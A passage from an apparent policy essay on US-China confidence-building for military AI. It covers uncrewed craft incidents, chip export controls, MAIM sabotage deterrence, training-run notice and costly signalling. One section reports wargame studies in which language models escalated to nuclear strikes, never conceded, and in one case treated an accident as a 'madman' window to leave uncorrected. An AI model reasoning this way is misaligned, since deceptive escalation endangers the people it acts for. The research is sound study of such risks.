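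The case most like the frigate example occurred in the Arabian Sea on 3 February 2026, when an American F-35C shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone near the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The US military said the drone had approached "with unclear intent" and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, kept coming despite American attempts to de-escalate. The carrier was about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast, according to TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone*. The incident came hours after Iranian forces had threatened an American tanker, and American officials warned that it could lead to conflict, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*.

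None of these accounts establishes whether an Iranian operator was steering the drone. If one was, he ignored the warnings or wanted to see what the Americans would do. If the drone was flying a fixed route with nobody watching, a warning that works on a pilot could have had no effect. The Americans had to make the same decision either way, and an agreed turn-away signal would have helped them tell which case they faced.

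In June 2026 a small uncrewed boat called a Lightfish came close enough to a Chinese destroyer to film it, about 105 kilometres northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. The boat belonged to Seasats, a Californian company that makes autonomous vessels, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). The report does not say whether anyone was steering, but the company's chief executive was pleased with the footage, so the approach was probably deliberate. The day after the report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman warned against dangerous approaches to Chinese naval vessels, according to Xinhua's *China warns against dangerous approaches to naval vessels* (2026).

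The 1972 agreement would not have covered the Lightfish even if China had been a party, because Seasats is a private company. The company has won more than $100 million in US government contracts, so China may not care much that it is private. But the US could still disown the boat as easily as China could disown its fishing trawlers in 2009.

The evidence does not show that an autonomous decision caused any of these four encounters. People chose to seize the glider and to crowd the MQ-9, so rules for software would not have changed either event, though rules for how sailors and pilots behave around uncrewed craft might have. However, four well-publicised cases are a poor sample, because a navy has good reason to keep quiet about a software fault that sends its boat off course, and its rival may never learn why the boat turned.

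### What wargames show about machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early wargame in which people commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. This complicates the case for marking, because if switching a fleet to full autonomy is a threat, a light that shows the change will convey that threat, even if the two navies introduced the light as a safety measure.

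The game was exploratory and predates today's AI. In most newer experiments, researchers had language models act as national leaders or their advisers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues tested five models in 2024, including GPT-4, and found that all of them escalated at first. Most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, though rarely.

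#### Accidents that only one side knows about

The most relevant experiment, in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), included simulated accidents. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

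Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The chance on any single move did not have to be large. The games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides, and a 6 per cent chance per move would produce at least one accident in about 85 per cent of games of that length:

1 − 0.94³¹ ≈ 0.85

The same arithmetic applies at sea, where a fault that rarely appears in any one encounter becomes likely over a season of patrols.

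The models' reasoning sometimes favored leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the accident "provides a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini made a similar calculation in another game. A government could reason the same way and let a rival believe that a malfunctioning boat had acted on orders. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on each side to disown its accidents. It also fits the view of those Chinese strategists who see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage.

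Accidents did the most damage when a model had already escalated a long way. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised an already extreme choice. Payne also found that no model ever chose one of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a small concession to surrender. GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 900 in those games and 175 in games without one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

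#### The same question five times

Encounter rules depend on predictable behaviour, which *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured in eight AI models. The study used 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied which country had to decide and how the text framed the danger. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

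All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some of that inconsistency arose because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model vary its answers. A military could turn that setting down, but some of the differences would remain. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Language can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models compete for a fictional resource and only the language changes. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

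Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and the results may not carry over. The experiments also didn't involve steering a boat, so they are more relevant to an officer who asks an AI system for options after an incident than to collision-avoidance software. On a boat, the encounter rules should be kept out of the software that learns. A short, separate programme, which engineers can test thoroughly, can enforce the minimum distance and obey the turn-away code whatever the more complex software recommends.

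### Hidden code and cheap boats

A rival could not see that separate programme, just as it could not see the rest of the code. Observing a boat's behaviour would only partly solve this problem. If a navy watched 300 encounters with one type of boat and saw no violation, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the boat breaks the rules in fewer than 1 per cent of such encounters, since a boat with a 1 per cent failure rate would get through all 300 without a violation only about one time in twenty. But if those encounters took place on ordinary days, the navy would still know little about how the boat behaves in rare situations, such as in a storm or while someone is jamming its signals.

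A software update can also make those 300 observations useless, because it can change how every boat in the fleet behaves at once. Crews change too, but more gradually, since a navy replaces its captains a few at a time. The two sides could tell each other when a class of boat receives new navigation software, without saying what is in it. Captains would then know to give those boats more room for a few weeks.

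Two systems that each work well alone may behave badly together. If one boat has orders to approach unknown vessels to within 300 yards and another has orders to keep 500 yards from everyone, the first will chase the second for as long as their fuel lasts, perhaps into waters where neither should be. CNAS points to financial markets, where even simple trading programmes have reacted to each other in ways nobody expected. Joint tests could find such problems, but they would show each side how the other's boats behave. A simpler remedy is a common default that makes both boats slow down and call a human if an encounter lasts longer than, say, ten minutes. A drone aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it would have to turn for home instead.

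The low price of uncrewed boats may be the hardest problem. A Lightfish costs about $240,000, and the destroyer it filmed costs about a billion dollars, roughly 4,000 times as much. A government that would never risk a crew to get close to a rival's flagship may be willing to risk an uncrewed boat, and the rival may be just as willing to sink it. China's objection that safety rules encourage American patrols is stronger for uncrewed boats, because danger to sailors no longer limits the patrols.

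However, the low price of an uncrewed boat makes its loss easier to forgive. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. More uncrewed craft could therefore mean more collisions but fewer crises per collision. Whether the overall risk rises depends on how often a machine damages something with people in it, since a drone that killed thirty sailors on a frigate might start a war.

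States will also break rules that make a weapon useless. Under prize law, a warship had to provide for the safety of a captured ship's crew. Horowitz and Scharre write that submarines in the First World War could do this only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and that the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A turn-away code would also collapse on the first day of a war. But the code is meant for peacetime, when a patrol boat can keep a mile away and still do most of its work. Even a rule that states sometimes break has some use, because states can lie about their intentions more easily when there are no rules for others to cite, according to a Lawfare article on AI and armed conflict.

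### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Governments have discussed military AI mostly in large groups and in general terms. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on its responsible use, the first of them in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the participating countries supported the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, although their navies are the two most likely to need encounter rules for uncrewed craft.

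The United Nations has been more inclusive. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, and later talks have added another forum, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026). The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had already published *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a study of the risks intended to help prepare confidence-building measures. In June 2026, UNIDIR presented a permanent centre on AI, peace and security (UNIDIR, 2026). All five major nuclear powers have helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

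That money is the most encouraging detail, because Washington, Beijing and Moscow rarely support the same project on military technology. The centre planned to launch a forum on military AI in October 2026, but UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what it would do. The centre is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI. These could matter for encounter rules, because a manufacturer could fit every boat it sells with the same turn-away code.

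The record of cybersecurity talks is a reason for caution about talks on this scale. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks for lessons about military AI in the norms that states have developed for cyberspace. CNAS is more pessimistic about that record, which it blames on missing definitions and on governments that wanted to avoid limits on their own conduct. "Military AI" is at least as vague as "cyberspace", whereas a naval officer can measure whether an uncrewed boat is within a mile of a warship.

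The 1972 agreement was negotiated by two navies that kept running into each other. The closest equivalent to those negotiations today is the yearly maritime talks between American and Chinese officers, who already review how both sides follow the 2014 encounter rules. They could start by agreeing that those rules protect uncrewed craft and bind the people who operate them. Beijing has some reason to want this after the Lightfish incident. The Chinese spokeswoman spoke of preventing "unintended air and maritime incidents", which is close to what Soviet admirals wanted in 1970, when American ships and aircraft were crowding Soviet ones.

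## Can these measures help with disputes over compute?

Hotlines and encounter rules can do almost nothing about the conflict between Washington and Beijing over who may have advanced chips, in which each side understands fairly well what the other wants. They might help a little with a dangerous event around compute, which the two countries could also face. Examples include an unexplained failure at a data centre, suspected sabotage, or a large training run that a rival misreads as a bid for dominance.

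### Who may have the chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long expansion of these controls "in fits and starts", and the government both tightened and loosened them in 2026. In January, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case. It capped these exports at half of American sales of each chip. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could still buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

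In November Washington tightened the controls again by extending them to rented chips. Chinese firms that cannot import the best chips can rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. American rules already required a licence to ship such chips to a Chinese company's foreign offices, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A company now also needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned firms.

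The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the US government thinks traders there may divert chips to China.

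China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). China can retaliate forcefully. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. It then suspended them in exchange for a one-year suspension of an American export rule (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). The two governments eased that part of the dispute by trading concessions, which confidence-building measures do not require.

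American negotiators kept controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them out of the AI talks in September 2026, according to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, quotes no Chinese reaction to the exclusion, but notes that chip controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

The naval precedent supports that decision. Both navies could accept the Incidents at Sea Agreement because it did not address their rivalry, and for the same reason it could not settle the Black Sea dispute of 1988 over whether American ships had a right to be there. The dispute over chips is similar. When the United States refuses an export licence, it intends to keep the chips from the Chinese buyer, and an agreed procedure for refusing licences would not change who gets them.

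The 1972 duty to give advance warning of dangerous activities, which helps ships stay clear of a missile test, is less suited to chip bans because a company that hears of a coming ban buys as many chips as it can. Washington therefore has good reason to give little notice, and the November rule took effect within days of becoming public.

Brookings also recommends handling export controls separately from talks on AI risk. Beijing could still suspend those talks in protest over chips, as it suspended military talks in 2022. It did not do so in November, when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce between the two countries. Chinese officials may also find it hard to treat a warning from the Treasury as purely technical. The Treasury negotiated the incident channel,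 but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The case for sabotage, and against it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states may sabotage one another's AI projects. They write that a state with sole control of a superintelligent system might dominate all the others, and that if it lost control of the system, the others would also be in danger. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, first by secretly spoiling training runs and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

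They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. The comparison is loose, because in nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate for an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to attack to prevent one side from gaining too much power.

Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress to act sensibly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines Washington watching China stockpile chips and concluding that China is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. In this scenario, Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. A government could also miss real progress, because better algorithms don't show up in satellite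 photographs. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

The threat may also not be credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, and fears that each side would keep watching for one in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone.

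In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of the race itself, and would exist without MAIM. They propose one red line for rivals, against letting a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response.

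Hendrycks and Khoja are right that intelligence agencies will prepare to sabotage foreign AI projects whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it. The power grid is a weaker example, because everyone notices a blackout, while automated research happens inside a building. They also say that sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. If so, this matters for confidence-building, because governments that believe a rival may secretly damage their data centres will suspect sabotage in every ordinary breakdown.

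A hotline could reduce some of this danger. A worried government could ask about a training run before deciding whether to interfere with it, or tell its rival privately which activities it would find intolerable. Such a warning would be a threat, like Kosygin's in June 1967, but a private threat that the rival understands may be safer than letting it cross a line unknowingly.

Agreed limits would be harder to design. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Supporters of MAIM would object that such a promise removes the threat their plan depends on. A narrower rule would be closer to the 1972 agreement, under which the navies kept spying on each other but gave up mock attacks. The two governments could leave espionage alone and agree not to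 interfere with the systems that protect people in data centres, such as fire alarms. Violations would be hard to prove, but both governments could comply without losing much.

### A data-centre fire during a crisis

Suppose Washington and Beijing are in a crisis over Taiwan when fire destroys part of a data centre in Texas. An American company was two months into training its next model there. Its engineers find odd commands in the cooling system's records, and some officials want to disable a Chinese data centre in return.

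The timing is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. If the United States had 500 large data centres and each had a serious fire once in 200 years on average, the country would have two or three such fires a year. The chance of at least one in a six-week crisis would be about 25 per cent:

1 − e^(−(500 ÷ 200) × (6 ÷ 52)) ≈ 0.25

The United States asks China through the 2026 incident channel whether it was involved. China would deny involvement whether or not it was responsible, so its denial reveals almost nothing. It also can't support the denial by stopping an attack, as a government might after an intrusion, or by showing a record that proves none of its agencies was involved. If the Chinese officer has to wait two days for permission to reply, American officials may take the silence as an admission.

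The most useful message would probably come from Washington, because Chinese leaders who know they did not start the fire may still expect the United States to blame them and strike back. Washington can tell them that it has not reached a conclusion and that investigators are examining the backup batteries. It can also explain any military movements that China might mistake for retaliation, as Johnson did with the Soviets after the attack on USS Liberty.

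Investigators may need weeks to find the cause. The dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose would include consultation and review after an incident, where the two governments could discuss the findings. They could also agree beforehand not to retaliate for damage to a data centre before that discussion. A president who believed that China was about to burn down a second site would ignore the agreement. The company could also be an obstacle, because it might rather blame Chinese saboteurs than its own faulty wiring, and it would not want foreigners to see its building plans.

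### Notice of missile launches, 1988

A training run, like a missile test, can alarm a rival even when nothing has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by giving each other notice of missile tests. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that earlier agreements had left gaps. The 1971 Accidents Agreement covered only launches that would leave a country's territory toward the other side. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required each side to warn ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, but not to specify that the danger was a missile.

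In 1982 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of all long-range missile launches, and negotiators put the proposal into the draft of START, a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons. The treaty was still unfinished in May 1988, but the two sides had very similar language on launches, so the United States suggested signing that part separately, according to the Reagan Library (1988). They signed it in Moscow on 31 May.

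Each side must notify the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental missile or a long-range missile from a submarine. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new message. A cancellation doesn't require one either. The agreement has no end date, and either side can leave on a year's notice.

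It also protects secrets, because the notice for a submarine launch only has to name a sea or bay, or a quarter of an ocean. The notifying side also chooses how large to draw the impact area. START, which the two sides signed in 1991, required more detail about the radio signals that a missile sends back during a test, but it was a much wider treaty.

The launch notices were still in use in May 2026, when Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) called them one of the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk.

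### Could governments give notice of training runs?

Nobody appears to have turned Ruhl's idea of notice for major training runs into a version of the 1988 agreement. The closest text is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would require each country to report training runs above a certain size to an international body before they began. But the treaty is arms control, because inspectors would also have to approve these runs and larger ones would be banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four require an authority's approval before training.

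A simple notice would be easier to accept, but a rival could check much less of it than of a launch notice.

| | Missile launch | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can see | The rocket's heat, from satellites, soon after launch | The building, its cooling equipment and perhaps its power use |
| What stays hidden | Some details of the missile's design | Whether the chips are training a model, and what it will be able to do |
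| Duration | About half an hour | Weeks or months |
| If nobody gives notice | The rival sees an unannounced launch | The rival may never find out |

The 1988 notices are useful because each side compares them with what its own satellites detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even a large site looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. To tell the difference, a rival would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. A developer could also spread the work over many small sites, a growing practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a challenge for inspections. If a rival can't detect most unannounced runs, it can't treat the absence of a notice as evidence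 that no run is under way.

Public information fills only part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies can probably find more.

A true notice may also fail to reassure. Notice of a missile test reassures a government by correcting its mistaken belief that the test is an attack. But a government's fear of a rival's training run may be justified, because the run could produce a model that gives the rival a large advantage. Notice of the run would then confirm the fear, and if the government was considering sabotage, the government would learn when to act.

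#### Secrecy and thresholds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and predicts that similar disclosures about data centres will be manageable. That is plausible for locations, since large buildings are hard to hide. The date and size of a training run are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to guess when a new model will appear and how good it might be. Governments could keep the notice vague, as the 1988 agreement does for submarines, by giving only a month, a region and a range of sizes.

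Before governments could share information about frontier training runs, they would need to have it themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify their own government before starting such runs. Someone would then have to decide which runs matter, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

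A more basic difficulty in choosing a threshold is that training runs come in every size, whereas a missile is either launched or not. Governments usually measure training runs by the number of calculations involved, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that algorithmic progress will let developers produce dangerous models with less and less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the original threshold with one twenty-seventh of the compute, without having to give notice. A low threshold would avoid this for a while but would produce so many notices that officials might stop reading them.

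Much of a model's ability also comes after the main training run, when developers refine the model or let it reason for longer. They can do this in many stages, each below the threshold. It may be unclear when a run begins, especially if a company keeps training the same model for a year.

Governments could instead notify each other of any new data centre above 100 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find sites a tenth that size, so an unannounced one would be easy to notice. Each side could also announce planned shutdowns, which a rival might otherwise mistake for signs of an accident or an attack. The rival would still not know what the chips were being used for. Beijing might also think the exchange unfair, because permits and company documents already reveal a great deal about American sites.

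Washington and Beijing do not yet have an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, although China has one with Russia. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Washington to seek one with Beijing. Notice of launches would be a more realistic place to start than notice of training runs, because both governments can detect a launch and would not have to argue about how large a missile must be before it counts.

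## Do small agreements like these lead to larger restraint?

Supporters of starting small hope that an easy first agreement makes a harder one more likely later. For AI, the harder agreement would limit the technology itself, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. The easy one could build trust as each side sees the other keep its word, and officials who meet regularly could learn how to bargain with each other. It could also create an institution that later helps to run a limit on the technology. For a historical case to support this hope, the small agreement must have caused the larger one to come sooner, or to come at all, rather than merely preceded it.

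### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood gave the idea its best-known form in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a series of unilateral moves, in which one side builds a weapon and the other feels less safe and builds one too. He thought a government could reverse this process by announcing a small conciliatory step, taking it on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and inviting the rival to reciprocate. If the rival did, the government's next step would be larger. Osgood called this strategy Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

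GRIT doesn't require trust at the start. A government keeps its nuclear forces throughout, so a rival can't gain much by exploiting any single step. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* calls the hoped-for result a "tension-reduction race" and says the United States could reverse its steps without major harm to its security if the rival did not respond.

*Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) discusses forms such steps might take, including a public timetable for cutting a country's armed forces to a fixed level. Its subtitle describes the approach as "a strategy in search of a theory", a fair criticism because Osgood explained what a government should do but not exactly when a suspicious rival should believe it.

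### The summer of 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later Khrushchev responded by announcing a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

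The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that these months tested Osgood's idea and that it largely worked, since Moscow answered American gestures with its own. The Belfer Center article also lists reciprocal cuts in military budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for nuclear weapons, and says Etzioni overlooked initiatives that continued under President Johnson.

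In Etzioni's account, the process stalled that autumn partly because its success led the public to expect more agreements than the administration wanted to make. West Germany and other allies also objected, and an election year was coming.

The dates make it unlikely that the hotline led to the test ban treaty, or that Kennedy's speech led to the hotline. Moscow had accepted the hotline in April, two months before the speech. The line opened only after the three governments had signed the treaty, so no leader could have used it in the negotiations. At most, the hotline talks helped by showing that Washington and Moscow could reach a small agreement.

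The test-ban talks were also much older, having begun in 1958. In early 1963 the two sides were still arguing over inspections to detect underground tests. Washington wanted seven a year, and Moscow would allow three at most. Exempting underground tests had also been difficult because, according to a history from the Hoover Institution, Moscow thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in them. The negotiators eventually exempted those tests anyway. Each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors and little trust.

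An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that public fear of radioactive fallout probably would not have produced the treaty by itself. It credits the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. The crisis also revived the hotline proposal, so it may have led to both agreements without either one causing the other.

### 1972, and small agreements that led nowhere

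The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the strategic arms agreements were signed a day apart in 1972, but work on strategic arms had started first. Washington and Moscow opened those talks in November 1969, a year before Moscow agreed to discuss incidents at sea. Working groups within the talks produced the 1971 agreements on accidents and on satellite circuits for the hotline. The 1988 agreement on missile launches likewise began as part of a draft treaty on nuclear weapons. For the 1971 and 1988 agreements, negotiators working on something larger took out a piece they could settle sooner. This is nearly the opposite of the hope that small agreements come first and lead to larger ones.

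The arms build-up continued in the meantime. The Soviet Union had roughly 100 long-range land-based missiles in 1963 and roughly 1,600 when the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers in 1972. That agreement let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and both did. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty, all of them underground, than before it. The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but it did little to slow weapons development.

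Some rivals have made small agreements and never reached large ones. The United States and China have set up or joined at least eight crisis arrangements since 1998 without agreeing to limit any weapons. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 and have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, but both nuclear arsenals have grown. Small agreements don't reliably lead to large ones, though they might still make them more likely.

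There is better evidence that small agreements can create institutions that later ones use. Three months after Washington and Moscow agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles, and the centres carried the notifications it required. The centres probably didn't make the treaty possible, since the governments could have created another office for this purpose, but they did save officials some work.

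### When should a rival believe a step?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied much of the theory that Osgood's strategy lacked. Kydd (2000) modelled how states can reassure each other through costly signals, and developed the argument in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

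A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government is considering a conciliatory step that has a 50 per cent chance of leading to restraint on both sides. A government that wants restraint values that outcome at 6 points. A government that mainly wants to win the race values it at only 2. The step is therefore worth 3 points to one and 1 point to the other, before subtracting its cost:

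| Cost of the step | Net value if the government wants restraint | Net value if it wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 |

Both kinds of government would take the step that requires giving up 0.1, and neither would take the one that requires giving up 4. Only a government that wants restraint would give up 2.

Now suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the government wants restraint. If it sees the cheapest step, its estimate should stay at 40 per cent, since either kind of government would have taken it:

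(0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4

The step that costs 2 would prove the case completely if governments always calculated correctly and never bluffed. More realistically, suppose 60 per cent of governments that want restraint would take it, and 10 per cent of those that want to win. The estimate then doubles:

(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

Scholars disagree about how often states can find a step that gives up enough to be credible but is not too risky to take. Pessimists think states have to assume the worst about each other, while optimists think a well-meaning state can always find such a step. Yoder and Haynes (2020) found support for Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, although the participants risked much less than governments do.

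Etzioni himself regarded Kennedy's testing halt as mainly a psychological gesture. The United States had just finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results. The Soviet bombers were probably due for retirement anyway. Both steps therefore resemble the one in the example that gives up the least. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader to whom Kydd applied the model, gave up much more in December 1988, when he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

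Kydd's argument implies a tension in Osgood's strategy. A step that a government can reverse without major losses is safe to take, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of what the government wants.

Words alone can sometimes reveal a government's intentions. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it can also build weapons, find new allies or strike first. A government that makes a threat risks provoking those responses, so its willingness to do so is evidence of its intentions. This is relevant to a private warning about AI sabotage, but less so to a friendly statement about shared risks, which doesn't risk provoking anyone.

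### What an AI channel could contribute

By Kydd's standard, agreeing to set up the 2026 incident channel required very little sacrifice. Even a government determined to win the AI race wouldn't want its rival to mistake an accident for an attack, so it would accept the channel about as readily as a government that wanted to slow down. Beijing and Washington have therefore learned almost nothing from the agreement about whether the other would ever limit its own AI development.

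If the two governments use the channel, however, it could give them some of what they would need for a later agreement on limits, such as named counterparts. At Geneva in 2024, American technical experts met Chinese political officials, but people who had handled several incidents together would know which questions the other side could answer.

They might also agree on what counts as a serious incident, which they have not yet done. That would help only partly, because limiting dangerous models also requires an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects may therefore matter more for later limits than the channel does.

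A record of honest reports would be harder to build and more informative. Admitting an embarrassing failure has some cost, so each admission can be a weak signal. Suppose a government that wants restraint would report 90 per cent of such failures, and a government that wants to win would report 75 per cent. Each report then multiplies the odds that the government wants restraint by 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. A 40 per cent chance means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, and after ten reports they become:

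(0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 4.1

Odds of about four to one mean a chance of roughly 80 per cent, so in this example ten slightly costly reports have the same effect as the one costly step above. This is the strongest version of the argument for starting small, but it works only if the steps are costly, because a thousand costless ones would leave the estimate at 40 per cent.

It also assumes that each report is a separate decision. A government that wanted a good reputation could report ten minor failures and hide a serious one. The rival would have to discover some failures independently to check whether the reports were complete. And a government can be honest about its accidents while racing as fast as it can.

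The channel therefore can't show that either side is slowing down. A drop in reported incidents might mean that a country was training fewer models, training them more carefully, or no longer reporting. A limit would require much more, as shown by the draft treaty on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the technology's development. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would cover any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s. The smallest data centres that satellites can reliably find are roughly 600 times as large, so a government would need inspections or records of who owns the chips.

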